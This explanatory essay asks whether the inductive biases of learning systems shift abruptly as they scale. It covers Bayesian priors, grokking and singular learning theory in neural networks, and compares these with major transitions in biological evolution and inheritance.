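# Whether learning systems undergo discontinuous shifts in inductive bias as they scale

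## What inductive bias is and why its stability matters for forecasting

Inductive bias is everything other than the data that determines which generalization a learner adopts. The term comes from machine learning but applies to any learner, including a child or a rat in a maze. Every learner needs an inductive bias because a finite set of examples always fits more than one rule.

AI developers have improved their systems largely by making them bigger. A system's inductive bias may change as it grows, either gradually or abruptly. Whether and how it changes matters to forecasters of AI progress because nearly all their evidence comes from systems smaller than the ones they want to know about. Some forecasters also look for precedents in biological evolution, which went through a few large changes in how living things store and pass on information, such as the recent emergence of human language.

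### Why examples never settle the rule

Suppose a program has to learn which toys belong in a box from two examples, a red ball that belongs and a blue cube that does not. "Red toys belong" fits both examples, and so does "round toys belong". The two rules give different answers only for red cubes and blue balls, which the examples don't include. If toys come in just these two colours and two shapes, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to sort the four kinds of toy into "in" and "out", and the examples rule out twelve. The four remaining rules are that a toy belongs if it is red, if it is round, if it is both, or if it is either, and the examples give no reason to prefer any one of them.

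Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, work through a similar case with blocks on a table. A small blue cube stays put and a small red sphere rolls off. A program biased towards describing objects by size and colour infers that small blue blocks are stable, while a program that uses only shape infers that cubes are. If both are then shown a small blue sphere, only the first wrongly predicts that it will stay put.

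Real tasks contain the same ambiguity. English speakers turn "The dog has eaten" into a question by moving "has" to the front. A learner that has seen only short sentences could adopt the rule "move the first auxiliary verb" or the rule "move the auxiliary of the main clause". The rules give different results for "The dog that has barked will eat", where moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "Has the dog that barked will eat?" Mueller and Linzen (2023) used this contrast in *How to Plant Trees in LMs* to find out which rule various AI systems prefer. They trained each system on sentences that fit both rules, then tested it on sentences that fit only one. Most measurements of inductive bias use this design.

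### Strength, correctness and preference

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the classic definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another ...". Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, pointed out that a program without any bias could do no better than random guessing on cases it had not seen. In their example, a program had to learn when a certain method of integration works. The method works for odd powers of the cosine, but the program's description language had a term for integers and none for odd integers, so the program could not form any description that agreed with the examples.

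*Shift of Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff, 1986) distinguishes the strength of a bias from its correctness. A bias is strong if it narrows the learner down to a small number of candidate rules, and correct if it lets the learner arrive at the true one. The cosine program's bias was strong but incorrect. *How to Shift Bias* (Turney, 1996) explains that a strong bias also has advantages, because it speeds up the search for a rule and makes the result less sensitive to errors in the examples. Turney still advised against a strong bias unless one has good grounds for thinking it correct, and added that one usually doesn't.

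*A General Framework for Induction and a Study of Selective Induction* (Rendell, 1986) also distinguishes two ways a bias can work. An exclusive bias removes some rules from consideration, so a program with no vocabulary for shape will never learn "round", however many blue balls it is shown. A preferential bias keeps all the rules and ranks them, so a program that tries colour before shape will still learn "round" eventually.

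Rendell measured the strength of a bias in bits. If objects have two attributes with eight possible values each, there are 64 kinds of object and 2⁶⁴ possible classes. By Rendell's count, picking out the right class takes 63 bits of information. If the program considers only classes that form a rectangle when the two attributes are plotted against each other, 1,296 classes remain and the examples need to supply only 9 bits. The restriction supplies the other 54 before the program sees any examples.

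Turney proposed measuring the strength of a preference by the number of training examples it takes to overcome it. Counting the rules a bias eliminates does not work for preferences, because they don't eliminate any.

### Bias as a prior probability

Bayes' rule puts all of this into one line. Write h for a candidate rule and D for the data:

P(h | D) ∝ P(D | h) × P(h)

P(h), the prior, is the probability the learner assigns to the rule h before seeing any data. P(D | h), the likelihood, is how probable the data would be if the rule were true. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the rules add up to one, is the posterior P(h | D). The four rules that correctly predict the labels of the red ball and the blue cube have the same likelihood. The posterior therefore ranks them exactly as the prior did, so the prior determines what the program concludes about blue balls.

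Turney's count of examples follows from the same formula. Suppose the prior favours "red" over "round" by 1,000 to 1, and one label in ten is wrong. A blue ball labelled "belongs" is then nine times as probable under "round" as under "red". Three such balls leave "red" ahead by 1,000 to 729, and a fourth puts "round" ahead. An exclusive bias would give "round" a prior of zero, which no number of blue balls could raise.

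Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum of two terms, one measuring how badly the rule fits the data and the other penalizing rules that were improbable before the data were seen. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates this with a polynomial that may include high powers of x, but with a larger penalty for higher powers. If the points lie on a straight line, countless wiggly curves also pass through all of them, but the line is chosen because it has the smallest penalty. If the points follow a wigglier curve, the improvement in fit outweighs the added penalty, and the higher powers are used. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias and argues that it works better than a hard restriction. In Wilson's tests, a 15th-order polynomial with such a penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-order polynomial,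 regardless of the amount of data.

Averaged over every conceivable problem, however, no prior beats any other, according to the "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s. In the version that Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) describe in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen cases over all possible yes-or-no classification problems. With the toys, for example, two of the four surviving rules put the red cube in the box and two leave it out, so any guess about it is right half the time. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) makes explicit that the theorem gives every possible problem the same weight, and nearly all possible problems are patternless noise. Goldblum and colleagues showed that real datasets compress far better than noise does, which is why a general preference for simple rules works in practice.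 A bias is therefore good or bad only relative to the problems a learner will meet, and a change in bias does not guarantee improvement, even when it comes with a more capable system.

### Where a neural network's bias comes from

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions containing a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training starts with random weights, and a procedure called the optimizer changes them step by step to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the actual next token. Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, on broad data such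 as books and web pages, and fine-tuning is shorter, later training on a particular task.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that in many tasks, a range of network designs can bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero. Different solutions then fit the training examples about equally well, and the inductive bias determines which one the network learns. Few engineers specify this bias as an explicit prior. It arises from several parts of the training process.

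One source of inductive bias is the architecture, the way a network's parameters connect. *Identity Crisis* (2019) isolates its effect in a very simple setting, where a network learns to reproduce its input from a single training image. Both "copy whatever comes in" and "always output this image" fit that image. Where a network ended up between these two rules depended on its depth, its starting weights and other design choices. Similarly, Mueller and Linzen found that adding layers to language models strengthened their preference for main-clause rules more than widening the layers did.

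The choice of optimizer also affects inductive bias. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) used three different optimizers to train small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, one after another. Even from identical starting weights, the optimizer Shampoo produced more compact internal representations, and its networks forgot less of the earlier versions. The difference was visible in the test scores in that experiment, but it isn't always. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that on financial data, where the signal is faint, optimizers can reach statistically indistinguishable test losses with different functions.

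The random starting weights, or initialization, act much like a prior. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes an experiment that trained 5,000 small networks to perfect accuracy on the same examples and recorded which functions they learned. With ordinary starting weights, the networks learned simple functions much more often than complex ones. With starting weights in the so-called chaotic regime, the preference for simplicity was too weak to offset the far greater number of complex functions, and the networks could generalize about as poorly as a learner with no preference.

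Earlier training also shapes inductive bias. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives this effect exactly for a very simple class of two-layer networks. Among all the solutions that fit the fine-tuning data, such a network reaches the one with the lowest total penalty. The penalty on each input feature depends on how heavily the network relied on that feature in pretraining, and features that were useful then generally carry a lower penalty. The relative size of the starting weights in the two layers doesn't affect the solution that pretraining finds, but it does affect the one that fine-tuning finds, so two networks that compute the same function after pretraining can learn different functions from the same fine-tuning data.

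A pretrained model therefore brings a learned bias to each new task. In the definition of bias, "the data" then means the data for the task at hand, and anything the model learned earlier counts as bias. Mueller and Linzen use the term the same way. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, observed this kind of bias forming. They fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa on sentences that fitted both a grammatical rule, such as "the main verb ends in -ing", and a superficial one, such as "the sentence contains *the*". Versions with little pretraining could represent the grammatical feature but still relied on the superficial one. Only the version pretrained on about 30 billion words favoured grammar with any regularity, and it needed few or no counterexamples to do so.

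### Why forecasters ask whether bias is stable

Forecasts of AI progress rely heavily on scaling laws, which are curves fitted to how loss falls as developers add parameters, training data or compute (the amount of calculation used in training). A common form for parameters is L(N) = E + A/N^α, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and researchers estimate the constants E, A and α from smaller training runs. If α is 0.3, using ten times as many parameters halves the second term. These curves have been accurate enough for developers to use them to plan large training runs.

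A loss curve does not show which rule a network has learned. Suppose a series of ever larger networks is trained and tested on telling red balls from blue cubes. All the smaller networks sort by colour, but the next one up sorts by shape. Its loss is exactly what the scaling law predicted, yet it classes a blue ball with the red balls, while the smaller networks class it with the blue cubes. A forecaster who had studied how the smaller networks treat blue balls would be wrong about the larger one, and the loss curve would not have shown the change. Extrapolating from small systems is safe only if the larger ones generalize in the same way.

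More training data reduces the influence of inductive bias where the data distinguish between competing rules, since in Bayes' rule enough such evidence outweighs any nonzero prior. But a billion more red balls and blue cubes would not show whether to classify objects by color or by shape, and people use AI systems in many situations that the training data did not cover.

The older literature is of limited help because it studied deliberate changes of bias. Gordon and desJardins write that interest in programs that alter their own bias while learning began around 1986. Turney extended a 1987 simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan of how learning can guide evolution, and concluded that such a program should start with a weak bias and strengthen it gradually. Nobody sets such a schedule for a neural network that gains parameters from one version to the next.

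Experts disagree about whether inductive bias weakens or strengthens as networks grow. Turney wrote in 1996 that more weights generally mean a weaker bias. Wilson holds that larger networks often have a stronger one, and Goldblum and colleagues found that larger versions of the language model GPT-3 favoured simple number sequences more strongly. These views can be reconciled, because a network with more parameters can represent more functions, and so rules out fewer, while its preference for some of those functions over others gets stronger.

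Recent experiments add to the evidence that inductive bias changes with scale. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) tested how strongly language models generalize over a taxonomy introduced late in training. Longer pretraining strengthened this tendency, and more parameters, with the amount of data held fixed, weakened it. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), small models that began on one kind of data did markedly worse on the next kind, even once they no longer showed the behaviour they had learned first. This handicap almost disappeared in sufficiently large models. Forecasters can account for changes like these if they follow a trend of their own. A discontinuous shift is harder to forecast because it is much larger than the earlier trend predicts over a small step in parameters, data or compute.

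## What would count as a discontinuous shift

Someone who reports that an AI system "suddenly generalizes differently" could mean that it draws a new rule from the same examples, that it has gained a second way of learning, or that it has begun to learn from what earlier systems worked out. Each of these changes could happen quickly or slowly, and a change that looks sudden on one graph can look gradual on another. A learner with a constant inductive bias can also switch from one rule to another when it gets more data, so a switch alone doesn't show that the bias has changed.

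### Three kinds of change

A shift in preference happens when the same learning process comes to favour a different generalization from the same ambiguous data. For example, the imagined networks went from sorting by colour to sorting by shape as they grew. Tests with ambiguous examples, like Mueller and Linzen's, can detect such a shift.

A new learning process is a second way of learning, with its own bias, that appears in a system that already learns. Natural selection shaped rat brains over many generations, but a rat can learn a maze within minutes through a different process. Large language models can improve at a task from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Researchers trace part of this ability to attention components called induction heads. Researchers can find a new process by switching off the old one, for instance by freezing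 the weights, and checking whether the system still improves.

A new inheritance channel is a new way for later learners to acquire what an earlier one learned. Writing was one, since it let people learn from authors they could never meet. Developers open another when they train a model on text that an earlier model wrote. Each learner's bias may stay the same, so a test with ambiguous examples could miss the change. To detect it, one would have to compare learners that have access to their predecessors' work with learners that don't.

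### Abrupt along which variable

Anyone who claims a discontinuity has to name the variable in which a small increase produced a large change in inductive bias. The usual candidates are the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the number of training steps (weight updates) and calendar time.

The same change can be gradual when plotted against parameters and abrupt when plotted against calendar time. Suppose a preference for shape over colour builds up steadily as networks grow from one billion to ten billion parameters. If a company releases a model at each of those two sizes and nothing in between, its users get the whole change on the day the larger model comes out. Calendar time, the usual axis for historical technology trends, also depends on budgets and release schedules, which have little to do with how networks learn.

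A shift is discontinuous if it skips the intermediate values rather than passing through them quickly, as a steep curve does. With few measurements, a jump and a steep curve look identical. If a preference changes completely while the parameter count triples, but each available model is ten times the size of the last, nobody can tell from those models whether the preference jumped.

Whether a shift looks discontinuous also depends on what is measured. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* gives the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump rises smoothly with training, but the probability of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once the height gets close to a metre. Some of the sudden gains in ability reported in language models may likewise come from how researchers scored the tests.

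Logarithmic horizontal axes, which are common in this field, can make a steady change look sudden. On such an axis, the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 100,000 to 1,000,000. If a score rises by the same amount at every training step and reaches 100% after a million steps, it is at 0.1% after a thousand steps and 10% after a hundred thousand. An ordinary graph shows this as a straight line. With a logarithmic horizontal axis, the score stays near zero for most of the graph's width and then rises steeply.

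"Phase transition" has a stricter meaning in physics than it does for the many researchers who use it for any abrupt change. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens et al., 2024) explains the strict meaning with the Ising model of a magnet. Physicists showed that some properties of the model, such as its magnetization, change discontinuously in the limit of infinitely many particles. In a finite magnet the change is smooth, but it gets steeper as the magnet gets larger. A phase transition in the strict sense is defined by what happens as a system grows toward infinite size, so a steep curve from a single network cannot establish one.

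### A flip without a change of bias

A simple calculation shows how behaviour can flip while the bias stays put. A learner watches someone toss a coin and considers two rules. Rule A is that the coin is fair, and rule B is that it has heads on both sides. The learner's prior favours A by 1,000 to 1. Every toss comes up heads. Heads is certain under B and has a probability of one half under A, so each toss doubles the odds for B. After n tosses, the probability of A is

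P(A) = 1000 / (1000 + 2ⁿ)

If every toss lands heads, the probability that the coin is fair is about 97% after 5 tosses, 49% after 10 and 3% after 15. A learner that always acts on the more probable rule treats the coin as fair through the ninth toss and as two-headed from the tenth.

Removing the evidence from the learner's beliefs shows that its bias never changed. After 5 tosses, the learner's odds are 31.25 to 1 for A, and the tosses favour B by 32 to 1. Multiplying 31.25 by 32 gives the original odds of 1,000 to 1 for A. The same calculation after 15 tosses also gives 1,000 to 1. If the bias had shifted in between, the two results would differ.

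The flip is also less sudden than it looks. Every toss halves the odds for A, and the drop appears only when the odds are written as probabilities. The probability of A takes a little over six tosses to fall from 90% to 10%, however strong the prior is. With a prior of 10³⁰ to 1, the learner would need 100 tosses to reach roughly even odds, but the fall from 90% to 10% would be just as quick. On a graph of all 100 tosses this fall looks like a jump, and the stronger the prior, the more it looks like one.

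With the stronger prior, the learner still gives A a probability of 99.9% after 90 tosses, and its behaviour offers almost no hint of what will happen ten tosses later. But a forecaster who could read the odds precisely could have predicted the switch from the first few tosses.

### The same flip in a neural network

A neural network doesn't hold two rules with neat odds. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function, provides a comparable calculation. It approximates how much posterior probability lies around each solution that a network could adopt:

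F = nL + λ log n

F is the solution's free energy, which is the negative logarithm of its share of the posterior, up to a constant that is the same for all solutions. The solution with the lowest F is therefore the most probable. Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss per example, log is the natural logarithm, and λ is the learning coefficient, which measures the solution's complexity.

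*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) defines λ using the parameter settings around a solution that have a loss within a small margin ε of the solution's own. The volume of this set shrinks roughly as ε^λ as the margin gets smaller. Halving the margin leaves a quarter of the volume if λ is 2, and about a thousandth if λ is 10. A large range of settings therefore implements a low-λ solution almost equally well. λ is half the number of parameters in classical statistical models, but it can be lower in neural networks.

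The term λ log n follows from this. With n examples, a learner can distinguish losses that differ by about 1/n. The settings it can't distinguish from the best then occupy a volume of roughly n^(−λ), whose negative logarithm is λ log n.

If a simple solution's loss is 0.01 per example higher than an accurate solution's, and its λ is 5 lower, then its error term is larger by 0.01 × n and its complexity term is smaller by 5 × log n. With 1,000 examples, these differences are 10 and about 35, so the simple solution is far more probable under the posterior. With 10,000, they are 100 and about 46, so the accurate solution is more probable. The differences are equal near n = 4,170. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of the simple solution drops from about 90% at 3,920 examples to about 10% at 4,420. The prior over the network's weights is the same at every n, as it was for the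 coin.

Up to n = 500, each new example adds more to the simple solution's complexity advantage than to its error penalty, so the preference for it gets stronger. If the formula held at such small sizes, a forecaster who extrapolated from measurements of that preference at 100 and 400 examples would predict the opposite of what happens later.

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested the formula on a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network compresses six features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. One solution arranges five of the features as a pentagon and leaves out the sixth, with λ = 7 and a loss of 0.069. Another arranges all six as a hexagon, with λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. The theory predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues drew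 samples from the posterior, the switch occurred between 600 and 700.

That result concerns an ideal Bayesian learner, which considers all possible settings of the weights at once. Real training follows a single path from one random start, and Chen and colleagues did not see it go from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest that high barriers between two solutions can block such a move. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), it is still a central open question whether the theory also predicts the solutions reached by gradient descent, the standard training method.

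Some evidence suggests that a similar trade-off operates during training. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of number pairs. Each sequence followed one of M fixed linear relationships. A network could use a general method that works for any linear relationship, or a more accurate one that relies on memorizing the M relationships in the training data. When M was between 16 and 128, the networks first approached the general method and later moved to the memorized one, and the estimated complexities of the two methods broadly matched what the theory required. When M was 362 or more, the networks stayed with the general method until training ended, although the Bayesian theory implies they should eventually leave it.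 Carroll and colleagues could not determine why.

Researchers can identify when a network switches strategies without showing that the switch was abrupt. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) places the switch at the point where a network's outputs become closer to those of a memorizing predictor than to those of a generalizing one, but a gradual change would also pass through such a point.

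### Grokking

The best-known case of a sudden change during training is grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and learns the underlying rule only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered it in small transformers trained to fill in gaps in arithmetic tables. In one task the network learned division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12. It saw half the table, with each number given as an arbitrary symbol. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect on it only close to a million.

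Power and colleagues plotted this on a logarithmic axis, which makes the rise look abrupt. On a linear axis, the flat stretch would take up the first tenth of the graph and the rise would take up the rest. The delay is real, but the logarithmic axis exaggerates how sudden the improvement was.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm a network learned for addition modulo 113. The network places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation, using five frequencies. Knowing this, the researchers could measure how much of the algorithm was present earlier in training. In one measurement they removed everything except the five frequencies from the network's output, and in another they removed only those five.

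For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorized the examples. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually built the circular algorithm, while its loss on unseen sums stayed flat. That loss dropped suddenly only in the last phase, up to about pass 14,000, as the network shed what it had memorized. Nanda and colleagues concluded that grokking isn't a sudden shift. By their measures, the change was continuous, and most of it happened before it showed up in test scores. However, these measures required knowing the final algorithm, and they write that they have no general way to predict when the drop will come.

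They attribute the shedding to weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. The circular algorithm needs smaller weights than memorization does, so weight decay favours it. In their experiments, networks without weight decay or some similar pressure did not grok. Weight decay can't be a universal requirement, though, because Power and colleagues didn't use it in the run on division.

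Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, make the strongest case that something about the bias changes abruptly. They studied networks with very large starting weights and slight weight decay. While the weights are large, the network can fit the training data with tiny changes in their direction, and it behaves like a much simpler model whose features come from the random starting weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights exponentially until such tiny changes are no longer enough, and the network then moves towards a solution that fits the data with the smallest possible weights. Lyu and colleagues proved that this switch happens around the time (log α)/w, where α is the scale of the starting weights and w is the strength of the weight decay. The larger α is, the shorter the switch is relative to the time before it.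 They also constructed tasks in which the early solution generalizes and the late one doesn't, so test accuracy is perfect at first and then collapses, which they call misgrokking.

In grokking, the network sees the same examples over and over, so more data cannot explain the change in how it generalizes. Whether its inductive bias shifted depends on what counts as the learner. If the learner is a network trained for a set number of steps, then a short run and a long run adopt different generalizations from identical data. That is a shift in preference, and it is abrupt in training steps when measured by test accuracy. If the learner is the entire training procedure, run until nothing changes, then its bias was the same all along and the memorizing network had not finished training. The first definition is more useful to forecasters, because developers stop training long before that point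 and people use the resulting models. On either definition, grokking involves no new learning process, because the same optimizer adjusts the same weights throughout.

The amount of data still affects the outcome. Power and colleagues, working with another table, found that when networks trained on 25–30% of it, each percentage point less added 40–50% to the time they needed to generalize. At that rate, going from 30% down to 25% makes training five to eight times as long. A researcher who trains for a fixed number of steps would therefore see generalization appear quite suddenly as the training set grows, even though the network would also have generalized on less data if trained for longer.

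*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) reports the reverse experiment. Networks that had already generalized continued training on only part of their data, and when that part was small enough, they stopped generalizing. Their final accuracy varied smoothly with the number of examples left. These networks could keep about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch needed around 2,000 to reach it. Here, what a network learned earlier acts as part of its bias, much as pretraining does.

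Grokking doesn't require a large network, or even a neural one. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression. Grokking shows that how a model generalizes can change late in training, but it is weak evidence that inductive bias jumps as networks gain parameters.

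### From position to meaning

Cui and colleagues analysed a transition along a different variable, the amount of data. They studied attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each token draws on the others. Attention can select words by position, for example always the previous word, or by meaning, whichever words are relevant. Their model has a single simplified attention layer and is trained on "sentences" of two random tokens. It is trained to imitate a target that combines both kinds of attention, with a weight of 30% on position in their main example.

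This model has a positional solution, which relies partly on position and ignores the target's use of meaning, and a semantic solution, which relies largely on meaning. Cui and colleagues calculated the training loss of each as a function of n/d, the number of training sentences divided by the number of dimensions that represent a token. The positional solution has the lower loss below a critical ratio, and the semantic solution has the lower loss above it. This is a phase transition in the strict sense because they derived it in the limit where n and d both go to infinity at a fixed ratio. Experiments with 1,000 dimensions agreed well with the theory.

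Here the inductive bias stays fixed while the amount of data increases. The architecture and the training objective, including its penalty on large weights, are the same on both sides of the threshold. As in the coin example, the best available answer changes because the evidence has changed.

The threshold marks where the lowest point of the loss moves from one solution to the other, but training may not find that point. To reach the semantic solution reliably, Cui and colleagues had to start the network at the target's weights, which are the answer it is supposed to learn. From random starting weights, training could end at either solution or get stuck somewhere else. ScienceBlog's *AI Language Models Learn Like Children, Then Flip a Switch* describes a network that abruptly changes strategy as its training continues. That would be a jump over training steps, but the calculation compares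 the best solutions for different amounts of data.

Because the threshold is a value of the ratio n/d, growth can also push the model back across it. Doubling the number of dimensions while keeping the number of sentences fixed halves n/d, and the positional solution may become the best one again. More dimensions mean more weights, so in this case adding parameters and adding data have opposite effects. When the data and the dimensions both stay fixed, the starting weights alone can determine whether the trained network relies on position or meaning, which is a difference in inductive bias.

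## Major transitions in evolution and new systems of inheritance

In their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed the largest changes in how living things store and pass on information. How useful these changes are as precedents depends on what they have in common and how quickly each one happened.

### The eight transitions and their revision

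Jablonka and Lamb (2006), in *The evolution of information in the major transitions*, give the original list as follows:

1. from replicating molecules to groups of molecules inside compartments, the forerunners of cells
2. from separate genes to chromosomes, which join genes together
3. from RNA that both carried information and drove chemical reactions to DNA as the carrier and proteins as the enzymes
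4. from simple cells such as bacteria (prokaryotes) to cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes)
5. from asexual clones to sexual populations
6. from single cells to multicellular organisms with specialized cells
7. from solitary individuals to colonies in which some members do not reproduce
8. from primate societies to human societies with language

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry observed that the major transitions changed how organisms store, transmit or interpret information. They also observed that in most transitions, units that had reproduced on their own could afterwards reproduce only as part of something larger. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria, but most of their genes have since moved into the cell nucleus and they are unlikely ever to live independently again.

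Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, cut the list of major transitions to seven. He merged the origin of chromosomes into the origin of cells. He also merged the origin of sex into the origin of eukaryotes, because mating pairs neither become parts of larger units nor produce new mating pairs. He added the origin of plastids, the photosynthetic structures in plants and algae that descend from bacteria inside a host cell.

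The revised theory treats the appearance of new individuals as a separate dimension from the appearance of new ways to store, use and transmit information. New individuals form either from similar units that stay together, like the cells of an animal, or from different units that join, like a host cell and the bacteria inside it.

Szathmáry also introduced "limited transitions", which resemble major ones but did not lead to a vast range of new species. *Paulinella* is an amoeba whose ancestors took in photosynthetic bacteria independently of plants. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) dates this event to 90 to 140 million years ago and lists three known photosynthetic *Paulinella* species. The lineage that acquired plastids more than a billion years ago includes over 500,000 species of land plants. The two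 events were much alike, and Szathmáry thinks nobody could tell at the time whether such a transition would turn out to be major or limited. Whether a transition counts as major therefore depends partly on what happens afterwards.

### Limited and unlimited heredity

New inheritance systems start with limited heredity, meaning they can transmit only a few types. Szathmáry describes how the genetic, epigenetic and linguistic systems later evolved unlimited heredity, in which the possible types vastly outnumber all the individuals that have ever lived.

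DNA is a template with four chemical letters, so a template of n letters has 4ⁿ possible types. Three letters allow 64 types and ten allow about a million. If 10³⁰ bacteria, roughly the number alive today, had been completely replaced every hour for the past four billion years, about 3.5 × 10⁴³ bacteria would have lived. A template of 73 letters has more possible types than that, and a typical gene has around a thousand letters.

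Zachar and Szathmáry (2010), in *A New Replicator*, classify a replicator by comparing the number of its possible types with the size of the population. By that test, a ten-letter template has unlimited heredity among a thousand molecules but limited heredity among a billion. Templates move gradually from limited to unlimited heredity as they get longer, because each added letter multiplies the number of possible types by four.

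Changing what the template is made of can have a much larger effect. Jablonka and Lamb describe the chemoton, a hypothetical early cell that the chemist Tibor Gánti designed. Its hereditary molecule is a chain of identical units, so chains can differ only in length, and there are 100 different chains of up to 100 units. If the chain has two kinds of unit, their order matters too, and there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, chains of exactly 100 units. Adding a second kind of unit therefore produces a discontinuity in the number of possible types. The population itself doesn't jump, because useful chains still have to arise by mutation and spread by selection.

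Unlimited heredity lets improvements accumulate. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* explains that lasting cumulative evolution requires far more hereditary variants than challenges the system is likely to face. Gánti's ideas led to the proposal that unlimited heredity marks the point where chemistry became sustainable life.

### More than one inheritance system

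Maynard Smith and Szathmáry discussed the transitions other than language mainly as changes in genes. Jablonka and Lamb define heredity more broadly, counting information as inherited whenever a receiver reconstructs a sender's state and variations in the sender lead to similar variations in the receiver. DNA meets this definition, as do several other things.

Epigenetic inheritance passes on differences between cells that do not depend on differences in their DNA. Liver cells and skin cells in the same body have essentially the same genes, yet each type divides into more cells of its own kind. Cell membranes also reproduce their own type, because a new membrane forms only in association with an existing one of that type. Jablonka and Lamb argue that complex multicellular bodies could not have held together without this cell memory. They add behavioural inheritance, in which animals learn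 from one another, and symbolic inheritance, which includes language.

A table by Jablonka and Lamb in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inheritance Systems* compares four inheritance systems (genetic, epigenetic, behavioral and symbolic). Genes pass mostly from parent to offspring, and new genetic variants generally do not arise in response to a need. Symbols also pass between unrelated individuals, and people can plan new variants. Both genes and symbols can transmit information that the sender never uses. For example, someone can pass on a recipe without ever cooking it, whereas an animal that learns by watching can pick up only what another animal does.

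The comparison is relevant to inductive bias because perception, emotion and thought influence which behavioural and symbolic variants arise. A new inheritance channel therefore adds its own bias to what gets passed on, even if learners' brains stay the same.

Jablonka and Lamb also want to add the nervous system to the list of transitions. They argue that if a transition is a change in how organisms store, transmit and process information, the nervous system should qualify, because it sends fast, specific signals between cells and stores memories in its circuits. They admit that they had overlooked it because they were looking at transmission between individuals, and neural signals travel within one.

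By Jablonka and Lamb's own classification, the nervous system began as a new learning process. It added a new type of hereditary information only later, when animals began to learn from watching each other. Szathmáry left the nervous system off the 2015 list but called the origin of such systems within organisms a major outstanding issue.

### Transitions as changes in what can evolve

Many accounts of how minds evolved pick out a striking new ability, such as language or imagination, as a major transition. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) argue in *Transitions in cognitive evolution* that this leads to a dilemma. If the ability was useful when it appeared, ordinary natural selection explains it and there is no need to call it a transition. If it benefited only distant descendants, its origin is unexplained, because selection cannot favour a trait for its future benefits.

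They propose that a transition is a structural change that alters a lineage's evolvability, the range of traits it can go on to evolve. Such a change can spread for a mundane reason, such as saving energy, and the animals may be able to do nothing new at first. Barron and colleagues identify five structures, which differ mainly in how information moves through the nervous system:

- A decentralized system, such as the nerve net of a hydra, has no brain and works through local interactions between sensors and the cells that move the body.
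- A centralized system, such as a flatworm's, has a brain that combines signals from the senses and directs the whole body. Signals travel mostly one way, from sensing to movement.
- A recurrent system, such as an insect's, feeds its output back into earlier stages. Information can stay active for a while, so the animal can learn how events separated in time are related.
- A laminated system, found in vertebrates and in cephalopods such as the octopus, has many such loops that run in parallel and interact.
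- A reflective system, found in humans, can represent its own flow of information and change it to suit a task.

The step from the first structure to the second illustrates the argument. Linking ten organs directly to one another takes 45 connections, and an eleventh organ needs ten more. If every organ connects to a central hub instead, ten connections are enough, and an eleventh organ needs only one more. A hub could therefore evolve just because it needs fewer connections. Once it exists, information from different senses comes together in one place, and descendants can evolve ways of learning from combinations of sights, smells and touches.

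The new structures also have drawbacks, since damage to a hub can disable the whole animal and recurrent networks are harder to train. Barron and colleagues deny that the sequence is a ladder with humans at the top.

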